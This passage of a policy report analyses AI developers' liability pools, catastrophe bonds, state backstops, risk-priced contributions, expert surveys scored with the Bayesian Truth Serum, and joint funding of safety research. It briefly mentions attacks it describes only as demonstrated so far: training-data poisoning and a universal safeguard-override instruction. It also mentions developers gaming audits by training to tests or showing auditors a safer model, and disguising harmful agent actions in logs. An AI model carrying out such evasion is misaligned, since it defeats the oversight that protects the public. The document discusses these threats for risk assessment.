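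Under the last rule, a public authority decides each case. It could rescue a developer whose collapse would make matters worse, but members could not know in advance what they might owe. The rule would also invite lobbying by any developer large enough to have political influence.

Friedman thinks the exhaustion rule is the neatest way to keep developers careful, but he doubts it is the best rule for AI. A developer might be close to an important safety discovery when it fails, and its staff and assets might go to a less scrupulous competitor or a foreign rival. He suggests that the law could keep exhaustion as the default and allow exceptions, or treat the peers' payments as loans that the rescued developer must repay. Any failing developer could claim to be close to a discovery, so the exceptions would need a strict test.

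Commercial insurance would raise the point at which the peers start paying, but only slightly at present. In the invented example, the roughly $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly holds would raise it from $20 billion to $20.3 billion. Friedman acknowledges that his scheme depends on liability law. If courts rarely find developers liable, the peers face little risk of having to pay.

### The layer that members share

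Nuclear operators and shipowners share losses even when none of them has gone bankrupt. Under the Price-Anderson Act, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, ordinary insurers pay about the first $500 million of damage from an accident. All nuclear operators together pay roughly the next $13 billion, through assessments that fall due only after an accident. The government is responsible for the third layer.

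The shipowners' Protection and Indemnity Clubs start sharing losses at a much lower threshold. Twelve clubs insure more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships. In Afroze's account of the 2025–26 arrangements, the clubs share any claim above $10 million. They jointly buy reinsurance for individual claims of up to $3.1 billion, and they own a reinsurer, Hydra, that provides some of the cover. If a claim exceeds the reinsurance, the members must contribute again under an overspill agreement, up to a final limit of about $9 billion.

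In Friedman's terms, both industries use a low fixed sum. With a $500 million retention, a $5 billion loss in the invented example would cost the developer at fault $500 million and each of its four peers $1.125 billion. The peers would have good reason to watch one another for medium-sized accidents as well as catastrophes, but the developer at fault would have much less at stake.

The table compares these layers with the main proposals for AI.

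| Arrangement | Pays first | Pays next | Pays above that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Insurers, about $500 million | All nuclear operators, about $13 billion | Government |
| Shipowners' clubs | The shipowner's own club, $10 million | All clubs, then mainly reinsurers, up to $3.1 billion | All clubs again, up to about $9 billion |
| Friedman | The developer at fault | The other developers, by riskiness | No further layer |
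| Stetler | Private insurers | An industry pool, for recurring losses | Federal reinsurance |
| Afroze | One sector's pool, $50 million | All sectors' pools, up to $500 million | Reinsurers |
| CSIS | The developer or its insurers | An industry-funded pool | Federal government |

None of the private layers with stated limits could pay for a $100 billion catastrophe in full. The nuclear scheme's private layers would cover about 13.5% of it, and the shipowners' clubs about 9%. Copying an older scheme's structure is fairly easy, but an AI pool would still need to find the money. Afroze would pass everything above $500 million to reinsurers, who currently sell little cover for AI.

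Suppose the five invented developers adopt the exhaustion rule and each guarantees the others' liabilities with all its assets. The developer at fault pays the first $20 billion, its four peers pay the next $80 billion in equal shares, and the state pays the rest. The table shows what each would pay for three sizes of loss. The last two columns show the payments if the pool limits each peer to $5 billion.

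| Loss | Developer at fault | Four peers, no cap | State, no cap | Four peers, $5 billion cap | State, $5 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $60 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion | $0 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| $300 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion | $200 billion | $20 billion | $260 billion |

The pool pays nothing toward a $5 billion loss. A $60 billion loss bankrupts the developer at fault and takes half of what each of its four peers can afford. Without the cap, a $300 billion loss bankrupts all five developers, and taxpayers still pay two-thirds of it. The cap keeps the four peers in business by shifting more of the loss to taxpayers.

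As in the contribution game, a cap weakens the case for shared research. If every catastrophe again costs $100 billion, each member of the capped pool expects to lose $200 million a year from its own accidents and another $200 million from its peers'. Its first dollar of research would save it only 80 cents, so no member would fund any voluntarily. The cap would have to exceed $7.5 billion per peer before members would start contributing voluntarily. Members who set a binding budget together would still spend about $693 million with the $5 billion cap, compared with $1.15 billion without one.

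### When several members fail together

These calculations assume that one developer fails while four others can afford to pay. An ordinary insurer mainly fears that one model's failure will harm thousands of customers at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that customers' shared dependence on a few models is the only genuinely new obstacle to insuring AI. A developers' pool can cope with this as long as the faulty model belongs to one member, because the other members can still contribute, even though the loss is larger.

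A flaw shared by several members is more dangerous to the pool. If two of the five hypothetical developers each cause a $100 billion catastrophe in the same year, the damage is $200 billion, but all five together can still pay only $100 billion. Without a pool, the two at fault would have paid $40 billion, so the pool adds $60 billion. If all five cause such a catastrophe, the damage is $500 billion and the pool adds nothing, because each member needs all its money for its own victims.

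*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes several ways in which many developers could suffer losses at once. Attackers might plant harmful material in training data that all developers use, or discover an instruction that overrides every model's safeguards. Developers also rely on common standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI agents to outside tools and data. As of July 2026, researchers had only demonstrated such attacks, and none had caused a major loss. Developers replace much of their software every few months, which limits how long a common flaw can last. A court ruling would be harder to fix, and a single appeal decision expanding AI liability could raise the potential losses of all five members on the same day.

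The pool might even create some of this risk. If it paid for a safety tool that all the members adopted, a flaw in the tool would affect them all. The founders could reduce this danger by funding more than one approach to the same problem, though this would duplicate some work.

The members' finances are linked too. Reti and Weil expect that an AI catastrophe would sharply lower AI companies' share prices just when the peers needed to raise money. If each peer could then pay only $10 billion instead of $20 billion, a $60 billion loss would use up all that the five could pay. A $100 billion loss would leave the state to pay $40 billion.

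Leung and colleagues suggest judging each arrangement by which obstacle to insurance it removes. By that test, a mutual of AI developers raises the largest loss the industry can pay, but it does not make its members' losses independent. It needs money from outside the industry to address that second obstacle.

### Catastrophe bonds as outside capital

A catastrophe bond is one way to raise money to cover losses. The sponsor, which could be a single developer or the pool, sets up a separate legal entity that sells the bond to investors and keeps their money in safe assets. The sponsor pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money goes toward the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends. Because the money is set aside before any disaster, victims can receive it even if every developer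 is bankrupt.

This security is expensive. Reti and Weil assume that investors in an AI bond would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year, and would demand four to six times that on top of the 2% for taking a poorly understood risk. The coupon would then be 10% to 14% of the amount covered. They think five large developers might each be willing to pay about $10 million a year, and the combined $50 million would buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. They believe the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators made cover compulsory and investors gained confidence.

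The invented pool has a 5% chance of a catastrophe each year, so the same formula gives a coupon of 25% to 35%. A $5 billion bond would cost the members $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion a year, for a layer with an expected annual loss of $250 million. It would also cover only a small part of a $300 billion loss. Bonds are a minor source of cover in other markets too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts their share of the cyber insurance market at about 0.5%.

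AI bonds may also be harder to sell than bonds for natural disasters. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely affects the rest of their investments, but an AI catastrophe probably would. Reti and Weil answer that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They also argue that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers and regulators assume, but it could equally mean that investors could not understand the bonds. Developers know far more about their models than investors do, so someone would have to inspect the models and estimate the risk before the bonds could sell. Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in this work.

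### Who pays above the limit

Only the state is large enough to cover losses that exceed the members' and investors' money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that governments already carry this risk, because no government could credibly refuse to help after a disaster. If the state will probably pay anyway, it is better off agreeing on terms beforehand, while it can still ask for something in return. The paper suggests security requirements, more transparency and regular payments. It adds that a government could give insurers summary results from its classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private company could produce.

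With the $5 billion cap in place, the hypothetical state would pay $60 billion of each $100 billion catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5% a year, the state's expected cost would be $3 billion a year. It would have to charge each member $600 million a year to break even, and charging less would subsidize the industry. The break-even charge is more than the $400 million a year that each member expects to pay for catastrophes itself.

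American terrorism insurance shows how such a subsidy can arise. The government shares losses with insurers and can recover some of the money later through surcharges on insurance policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* still calls the program a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard. By contrast, it finds that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest profit. That record offers limited reassurance, because a layer that pays only for very rare disasters can look profitable for decades and then lose everything in one year.

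CSIS prefers the nuclear model for the same reason, and insists that federal money should come after the industry's own. According to CSIS, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches a version for AI in which private insurance pays about the first $500 million and an industry pool pays an amount in the low tens of billions. The invented pool with the $5 billion cap is about that size, since it can raise $20 billion from the four peers. The report labels the proportions in its own diagram as illustrative, so these numbers are not a firm proposal. CSIS cares more about the order in which the parties pay.

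Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a dedicated market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyber insurance, so they think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would cost nothing because the government would never have to pay. That is true of claims payments, but developers might still take more risks because they knew the backstop existed.

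CSIS would hold the backstop in reserve until there is better data on AI incidents, since Congress could not otherwise judge how large it should be. Such data would help with the lower layers, where claims are likely to be frequent. It would help much less with the top layer, because the probability of a $300 billion loss is hard to estimate from even a complete record of chatbot errors and medium-sized accidents.

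## Setting each developer's contribution

In the invented example, each developer has a 1% yearly chance of leaving $80 billion of damage unpaid, which averages $800 million a year. Suppose an uncapped pool covers that damage and charges the developer $800 million a year. If the pool bases the charge on its estimate of the developer's own risk, the charge is risk-priced, and a developer that halves its risk saves $400 million a year. If every member instead pays a flat $800 million a year, halving the risk does not lower the charge.

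The developer would also expect to pay $100 million a year less out of its own $20 billion. Its total saving under the risk-priced charge is therefore $500 million a year, which equals the benefit to society of halving the risk. If the necessary safeguards cost $300 million a year, the developer would buy them under the risk-priced charge but not under the flat one.

Sharing losses equally after a catastrophe doesn't solve this problem. In the contribution game, a member that halved only its own risk would save $100 million a year, and its four peers would receive the other $400 million of the benefit. A risk-priced charge gives the whole benefit to the developer that took the precaution, but it does less for shared research. Each developer has the same $1 billion a year at stake as under equal loss sharing, so voluntary research spending would still stop at $347 million.

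This assumes that the pool notices when a developer becomes safer. If the pool lowered its estimate of the developer's risk only from 1% to 0.9%, the developer would save $80 million instead of $400 million.

### Barrels, reactors and banks

Older funds have often charged for something easy to count. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays for cleanup and damage after oil spills, has drawn much of its income from a tax on oil, set for years at 9 cents a barrel. The refinery or importer owes the same tax whether the oil arrives in a well-maintained tanker or a dangerous one. The tax is cheap to collect, but it encourages companies to prevent spills only by handling less oil.

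The fee that the American government once charged nuclear operators for indemnity had a similar weakness. The government calculated it by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by fixed numbers (Trout 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*). An operator could reduce the fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by running the plant more carefully.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which protects depositors when an American bank fails, comes closer to risk pricing. It calculates each bank's charge by multiplying a measure of the bank's size by a rate that depends on examiners' ratings and on financial measures such as capital and loan quality. A bank that holds more capital can pay a lower rate. But for about a decade before 2007, the great majority of banks paid nothing because the insurance fund had reached its target size. An AI pool that stopped charging once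 its reserves were full would also stop giving developers a financial incentive to reduce risk.

The FDIC can also check its formula against hundreds of past bank failures. An AI pool would have no such record, so it would have to rely on opinion or on indirect signs of risk.

### Trout's fee

Trout proposes asking experts, including the developers themselves. He designed the scheme for a government that indemnifies AI developers, but a pool could set its contributions the same way.

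Any developer that trains a model above a threshold of effective compute would have to participate. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a factor for how efficiently current methods use them, since better methods let a developer train a more capable model with the same number of calculations. A government agency would estimate this factor, and the developer would pay a fee for each training run.

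The agency would also choose the disaster scenarios and estimate how much harm each would do. It would then survey experts, perhaps once a year, on how likely each disaster is within a given period for a model trained with a given amount of compute. The developers would have to answer, but most respondents would be independent experts. Insurers and government bodies could take part if they had no conflict of interest.

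The results would set a scale of fees that stayed fixed until the next survey. The natural formula multiplies each disaster's probability by its harm. If the survey put the chance of an $80 billion uninsured loss at 0.5% for one size of model and 1% for a larger one, the fees would be $400 million and $800 million.

A developer's own answers would not count toward its fee, so it could not lower the fee by understating the risk. A developer that skipped the latest survey could not train a new frontier model until it took part in another, and one that answered several in a row might receive a small discount.

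Trout expects this to cost less than relying on government inspectors, who would struggle to learn everything a developer knows. Developers could also reveal what their private information implies about risk without handing over the information itself. They would learn from the survey questions which dangers they had to reduce to lower their fees.

That last advantage is limited because Trout's sample question covers any AI system trained with a certain amount of compute, not a particular company's system. Suppose the five invented developers all train models with the same amount of compute and one of them halves its risk. The average risk falls from 1% to 0.9%, so every developer's fee drops by $80 million, and four-fifths of the total reduction goes to the four rivals that did nothing.

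The agency could instead ask about each developer by name, but independent experts would then need to know a lot about each company's precautions. The people who know most about those precautions work for that company or a competitor.

### How the Bayesian Truth Serum scores an answer

To encourage honest and careful answers, Trout would pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2004. It is meant for questions whose true answers the survey's organizer cannot check. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the other respondents will choose each one. The score has two parts:

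Information score = ln(actual share choosing the answer ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

Prediction score = α × the sum, over all answers, of actual share × ln(respondent's predicted share ÷ actual share)

The geometric mean is an average based on multiplication. For predictions of 10% and 40%, it is 20%. The positive weight α determines how much accurate predictions count.

The information score rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose a survey asks whether a disaster is likely, and 30% of respondents say yes when the group had predicted 20%. Each respondent who said yes scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.41. The other 70% chose an answer that the group had predicted at 80%, so they each score ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or about −0.13.

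If everyone makes the same 20% and 80% predictions, the information scores average about 0.03 per person. With α set to 1, everyone's prediction score is about −0.03, so the scores sum to zero. The method then only moves money between respondents, and the organizer would have to add a fixed payment to keep low scorers from losing money.

Weaver and Prelec (2013) explain in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that the method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who exaggerates tax deductions, for example, tends to think the practice is more common than an honest taxpayer does.

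Suppose that experts who privately think the disaster likely expect 40% of respondents to answer "likely," while the other experts expect only 15% to. A worried expert then expects the group's average prediction to be only about 22%, because the unworried experts predict 15%. That expert therefore expects to score about 0.59 for saying "likely" and −0.21 for saying "unlikely." An unworried expert expects about 0.05 for saying "unlikely" and −0.15 for saying "likely." Both expect to score highest by telling the truth, even though the worried expert expects to be in the minority.

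### When honesty is the best strategy

Prelec proved that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that a respondent who expects everyone else to be honest cannot expect to gain by lying. The proof assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs and update them rationally in light of their own opinion, so that two people who give the same answer also make the same predictions. It also assumes a sample so large that no single answer noticeably changes the totals. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions and point out that the method has other equilibria in which people do not tell the truth.

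Respondents must also value their payment in proportion to their score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), which examines the wider family of methods that score people's answers against one another's, points out that honesty may stop being an equilibrium when they don't. For instance, if the organizer pays a fixed bonus to the highest scorers, a respondent just below the cutoff may prefer a gamble to a safe, honest answer.

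A survey of only the five hypothetical developers would be far too small to meet the sample-size condition, because each answer would change a share by 20 percentage points. Suppose the group predicts that 20% will call the disaster likely. If only one developer does so, it scores zero. If two secretly agree to do so, the share becomes 40% and each scores ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever they believe. In a survey of 100 people, the same two would change the share by only two percentage points.

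Trout's independent experts therefore do more than dilute the developers' bias, and there don't need to be thousands of them. In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec found that scores stayed fairly stable as the number of respondents grew from 10 to 36.

The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a later version inspired by Prelec's method, scores each respondent against just two others. As *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) describes it, the method takes a second person's prediction of how many people will say "high," moves it up if the respondent answers "high" or down if the respondent answers "low," and scores the result against a third person's answer. If the prediction is 30% and the adjustment is 10 points, answering "high" gives the respondent a higher expected score only if they think the third person is more than 30% likely to say "high."

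However, respondents who can give only two answers can't report everything they know. An expert who puts the risk at 0.9% and one who puts it at 0.1% might both have to say "low." *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* finds that, in this situation, only certain cutoffs between "low" and "high" are stable. An agency that wanted to know whether the risk exceeded 1% might therefore get answers based on a slightly different cutoff.

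The fee gives developers another reason to lie. Suppose a survey has 50 respondents, including five developers, and all of them believe the yearly risk is 1%. The agency sets each developer's fee from the average of the other 49 answers. If the five developers agree to answer zero, the average used for each of their fees falls from 1% to about 0.92%, and each saves about $65 million a year. Trout proposes heavy fines for such agreements and rewards for whistleblowers. The agency could also use the median, which would stay at 1% in this example.

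Trout argues that excluding a developer's own answer from the calculation of its fee also makes collusion unstable, because a developer that breaks an agreement to understate the risk raises its competitors' fees without changing its own. But the same incentive also encourages developers to exaggerate the risk. A developer that claimed the risk was 10% would add about $147 million a year to each rival's fee. The payments for good scores would have to outweigh the temptation to exaggerate as well as the temptation to understate.

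Published forecasts can weaken the method even if nobody means to cheat. Suppose everyone has read that 30% of experts think the disaster likely, so everyone predicts 30%, and 30% of respondents then call it likely. Both answers score ln 1, or zero, so honest and dishonest answers earn the same. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Prelec himself identified this weakness and a similar problem that arises when people give the same answer for different reasons. One developer might think the risk low because its safeguards are strong, and another because it doubts that AI systems are capable enough to cause the disaster. The two would probably make different predictions about everyone else's answers.

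Trout would bar participants from running their own expert surveys just before the official one. This would not stop journalists or academics from publishing theirs. It also does not account for the program's own fee scale, from which every developer could infer roughly how the experts answered the year before. An annual survey would work best in years when opinion had changed a lot.

The survey could be wrong even if every expert answers honestly. The method rewards people for saying what they believe, so if nearly all experts misjudge a risk in the same direction, their scores will not reveal the mistake.

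### Experiments with the truth serum

Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking people which names and terms they recognized. One-third of the items were fake, so claiming to know them was a sign of dishonesty or carelessness. Their first experiment had 133 participants and four sets of incentives. Some participants could earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which tempted them to exaggerate. Some learned that the third of participants with the highest truth-serum scores would earn $25 each.

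Without the truth serum or the temptation to exaggerate, people claimed to recognize 20% of the fakes. The temptation alone raised this to 42%. With the truth serum it was 14%, whether or not people also had the temptation. However, the researchers had deliberately made honesty pay better. A participant could gain about $4 by claiming to know everything, but could expect about $8 for being honest.

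Each hypothetical developer could save $65 million by colluding. A reward in the same proportion to that saving would be about $130 million a year, which is more than a token fee for filling in a questionnaire.

Another experiment in the same study paid people in proportion to their scores and showed them their earnings after each item. Participants with both incentives became less likely to claim the fakes as the quiz went on, apparently because they learned that exaggeration cost them money. A separate group of 27, who were paid without an explanation of the method, claimed to recognize 19% of the fakes, compared with 24% for people without the truth serum and 13% for those who had received an explanation. Developers answering one survey a year about disasters that may never happen would have far less feedback to learn from.

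Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, found that the method also improved honesty in much larger groups. They used tasks such as reporting coin flips, where they could not check individual answers but knew roughly how many heads to expect.

Recent results on sensitive opinions have been less encouraging. In a preregistered study, *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements, such as one calling some groups inferior to others. They expected truth-serum payments to make people admit to more unpopular opinions, but the average agreement score, on a scale from 10 to 50, was about 23 with the payments and 25 without them. Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to show that the money was real, made no clear difference.

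It is hard to tell what went wrong. The bonuses totalled at most £1, which may have been too little to persuade people to admit something embarrassing. People may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Neville and Williams acknowledge that they may have misjudged which opinions their fairly young and educated participants found embarrassing, in which case some of the lower scores could have reflected honest answers. They report that a 2022 study by Schoenegger and Verheyen, which had also fixed its plan in advance, failed to reproduce an earlier positive result.

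Trout wrote in 2024 that the available studies agreed with the theory, although he called for more tests. The evidence now looks more mixed. Researchers have continued to find uses for the method, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses Prelec's score to train language models, in groups of 64 responses. But training a model is very different from getting a company to admit that its product is dangerous. None of these experiments tested organizations whose answers could cost them millions of dollars.

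### Compute, revenue and audits

A pool could avoid surveys by using a formula like Friedman's, which relies on inputs such as compute and revenue. Compute is a rough measure of how capable a model might be, but it does not measure how well the developer has protected the model. A charge based on compute alone would also rise if a developer used more compute for safety training.

Developers could also respond by training just below a threshold or by splitting one large project into several smaller runs. Effective compute is even harder to verify than raw compute because the efficiency factor depends on trade secrets. A developer that found a way to train three times as efficiently would have reason to hide it, since the agency might otherwise treat its next run as three times as large.

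Revenue reflects how widely customers use a developer's products and how much the developer can afford to pay. It is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a company might keep its most dangerous model for internal use and earn nothing from it directly. A large technology company could also reduce its reported AI revenue by bundling AI into other products.

Safety audits measure precautions more directly. An auditor could examine a developer's security, test its models for dangerous capabilities and check whether staff follow the company's own rules. The pool could then charge developers less for better results, just as the FDIC uses its examiners' ratings to help set banks' premiums. But developers could train their models to do well on familiar tests, or give the auditor a safer version than the one they use themselves. Trout's doubts about government inspectors apply here too, although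 a pool that required members to give it full access might learn more than an outside agency.

### Pricing from what AI agents do

An insurer can directly observe the behavior of AI agents already at work. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) proposes pricing insurance from action records, the logs of commands and messages that an agent produces during a task. The proposed policies would cover the businesses that use agents, but a developers' pool could combine records from each member's customers.

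Fixed rules sort an agent's actions into types such as reading, writing and deleting. They score each action for how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain its outcome is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly the agent would be responsible for any damage. The score for how hard an action is to undo multiplies the others, so reading a file adds no risk. The rules then estimate the expected claim by combining the results with the terms of the policy and the value of the customer's assets, since a command that is harmless on a test server might be disastrous in a bank.

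Xu and colleagues used 25,000 simulated tasks to compare a flat insurance price for everyone who used the same product with a price based on the action record. The flat price was wrong by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for the price based on the record. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial businesses received subsidies of up to $55,000. When customers in the simulation could leave, the low-risk ones did, and the flat price rose toward the cost of insuring the riskiest.

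The $569 figure probably makes the method look better than it is. The simulated losses came from rules much like those that set the price, so some of the accuracy is built in. On 5,000 records of real coding tasks, the risk score ranked a riskier task above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network did slightly better, at 68%, but its prices would be harder to explain to a customer. Human experts accepted 295 of 300 labels that the rules produced. Xu and colleagues take this as support for the labels, but not for the dollar amounts, which they could not check against real insurance claims.

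The worst losses fell when the system used the records to stop risky actions or send them to a person for review, but not when it only set more accurate prices. On 1,000 real coding records, these steps cut the average estimated loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

Accurate prices did not keep the simulated insurer solvent either. It had to add a large margin for extreme losses, and fewer customers then bought cover. The invented pool would have the same problem, because its five members would contribute $4 billion a year at $800 million each and need 20 years to save the $80 billion it might owe after one catastrophe. With a 5% chance of a catastrophe each year, there is a 64% chance that one would happen in that time. A contribution equal to the expected loss can encourage care from the first year, but the pool would still need assessments or outside capital to guarantee payment.

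Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined job, fixed permissions and a history of similar tasks. They exclude open-ended exploration, self-improving systems and agents that set new goals for themselves. These are among the systems that matter most to a pool for catastrophic risks. Action records could still help the pool price more ordinary failures and notice early signs of trouble.

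The table compares these ways of setting a contribution.

| Basis for the charge | What it measures | How a developer could lower it without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Size of a training run | Split the run or hide gains in efficiency |
| Revenue | Commercial use and ability to pay | Bundle AI with other products |
| Trout's expert survey | What informed people believe about the risk | Collude with other developers |
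| Safety audit | Precautions and test results that the auditor can see | Train for the tests or show the auditor a safer version |
| Action records | What working agents have done | Leave risky tools out of the logs or disguise one harmful action as several minor ones |

A pool could combine size and risk, much as the FDIC does. It might calculate a basic charge from compute or revenue, which are easier to verify than opinions about danger, and then adjust it for audit results. Suppose the basic charge is $800 million a year, the best audit result halves it and the worst doubles it. A developer that moved from the worst rating to the best would save $1.2 billion a year. That would pay for a lot of safety work, but it would also give the developer a strong incentive to deceive the auditor.

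## Spending the pool's money on shared safety work

The five invented developers contribute $4 billion a year to their uncapped pool. If they spend $1.15 billion of it on research, the best budget in the contribution game, $2.85 billion is left for claims. If the research works as assumed, this is a good trade, because it cuts the risk to a tenth and the pool's expected claims from $4 billion a year to $400 million. The members still have to decide which research to fund.

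The pool could hire its own engineers, let an independent board award grants, or add to the money members give to projects they prefer. The choice affects who picks the work and who learns the results.

| Way of spending | Who picks the work | Who sees the results | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pool's own engineers | The pool's managers | Members, and the public if the pool publishes | The work stays close to members' current products, or the pool hides awkward findings |
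| Grants from an independent board | Outside experts | Usually everyone, since outside researchers want to publish | The board knows too little about members' systems, or has too little money |
| Matching members' gifts | The members | Whoever the terms of the match allow | Members trade favors or give through front companies |

### The pool's own engineers

Insurers in other industries have mostly paid for testing and standards. The electrical certification and car crash ratings mentioned earlier came from Underwriters Laboratories and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that car insurers founded the institute in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted, and that the institute also lobbied for airbags.

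Trout and colleagues say this contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. They don't estimate how much of the fall was due to the institute, which did not exist for the first 59 years of the period. Better roads, seat belts and emergency medicine also saved many lives. The example shows that competing insurers can keep a joint research body going for decades, but it provides little evidence of how much safety each dollar bought.

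An older German case is closer to a backstop pool because one body handled both insurance and safety work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe how a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the inspection organizations that now certify vehicles and much else.

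An AI pool's engineers could build shared tests for dangerous capabilities and investigate incidents at any member. Their main advantage would be access to confidential information. A developer might show the pool a near-miss report that it would never show an academic, and the engineers could check whether the other four members had the same weakness. With so few accidents to study, the engineers would have to learn mainly from tests and near misses.

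An insurer also has more reason to pay for research when it has no competitors. If five insurers each covered one of the hypothetical developers, the one that funded a useful method would get only a fifth of the savings, and the other four could charge less because they hadn't paid for it. The single mutual that Trout favors would avoid this problem.

Swiss building insurance offers a rough comparison. In most cantons, owners must insure their buildings with a public monopoly, while in the others private insurers compete. Economists who have compared the two systems report that the monopolies invest more in prevention. Besides facing no competition, however, many of the monopolies have public duties in fire protection. A mutual owned by AI developers would have no such duties unless the law imposed them.

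Even a pool with a monopoly would fund only research that lowers its own claims. The pool saves money when members' current products become safer, but it has little to gain from speculative work on systems that no member sells. Suppose a project would save the pool $1 billion in 15 years. If the pool discounts future savings at 10% a year, it will pay at most about $240 million for the project today, and less if members might leave before the savings arrive. Governments and charities would probably still have to fund most of this speculative research.

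Negligence law can give a monopoly pool a reason to resist higher safety standards. Courts decide whether a developer took reasonable care partly by looking at which precautions were known and affordable. If the pool publishes a cheap new safeguard, victims can more easily win cases against any member that has not adopted it. Because the pool covers every member, it might save money by keeping quiet about the safeguard or arguing that it is impractical. This problem mostly disappears under the no-fault liability that Trout prefers, since the pool then pays for accidents whether or not the member was negligent.

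### Grants from an independent board

A board of outside experts could support work that the pool's managers would consider too remote, and its grantees would normally publish. The closest existing case is the *AI Safety Fund* of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are founding members of the Forum, supported the fund when it began in October 2023, together with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund has a little over $10 million in total and pays for independent research on developing frontier models responsibly, limiting their risks to the public and testing what they can do.

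The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund at first. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The fund has distributed two rounds of grants, the first beginning in April 2024, and the Forum announced new grantees in December 2025. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent obstacles to progress in safety and security.

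The fund shows that competing developers will jointly pay for outside research, at least in small amounts. Google and Microsoft each have hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue, so the whole fund is less than one ten-thousandth of what either company takes in each year. The best research budget in the contribution game is more than 100 times larger than the fund, and it recurs every year. The comparison is slightly unfair because developers also do their own safety research, but each company controls the research it pays for.

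The fund had another weakness. An independent organization ran it for the first year and a half, but when that organization closed, the industry's own association took over. A backstop pool could guard against this by naming a successor in its founding documents and giving the board a fixed share of contributions, so it would not have to ask members for money each year.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a larger fund with a narrower purpose, paying for independent assessments of AI models. Many assessors are small organizations that depend on fees from the companies they examine. Some staff may own shares in those companies or hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie compare these conflicts of interest to those of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions consulting for Enron while it was supposed to be auditing the company's accounts.

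Under their plan, each leading developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this spending at $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they say is similar to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. A developer at the bottom of that range would owe an amount almost equal to the entire AI Safety Fund. The proposed fund would choose and pay the assessors, so a developer could not reward a lenient one with more work.

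An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors and move assessors between companies after a fixed period. They would also have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund.

A backstop pool would need such assessors anyway if it based members' contributions on safety audits. Five members each paying $10 million to $50 million a year would raise $50 million to $250 million, which could pay for a lot of inspection but only a small part of the ideal research budget. The members would own the pool and might prefer lenient assessors, so the separate non-profit matters as much here as in the original plan.

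### Matching gifts with quadratic funding

An outside board might not know which research would be most useful to developers, and developers might exaggerate a project's usefulness to get someone else to pay for it. Matching avoids this problem by making developers put in some of their own money. Trout proposes that developers and their partner research institutions suggest projects, that developers give to the ones they like, and that the government top up those gifts with money from its indemnity fees. The same method would work for a pool that collects contributions from its members.

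The size of each top-up would come from quadratic funding, a rule that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) proposed in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. If contributors give a project amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

and the sponsor pays the difference between F and the sum of the gifts.

Suppose the five invented developers give a project $4 million each. In millions, the square root of each gift is 2, the roots add up to 10, and the project receives 10², or $100 million. The developers gave $20 million, so the match is $80 million. If a single developer gives the whole $20 million, squaring the square root returns $20 million and there is no match.

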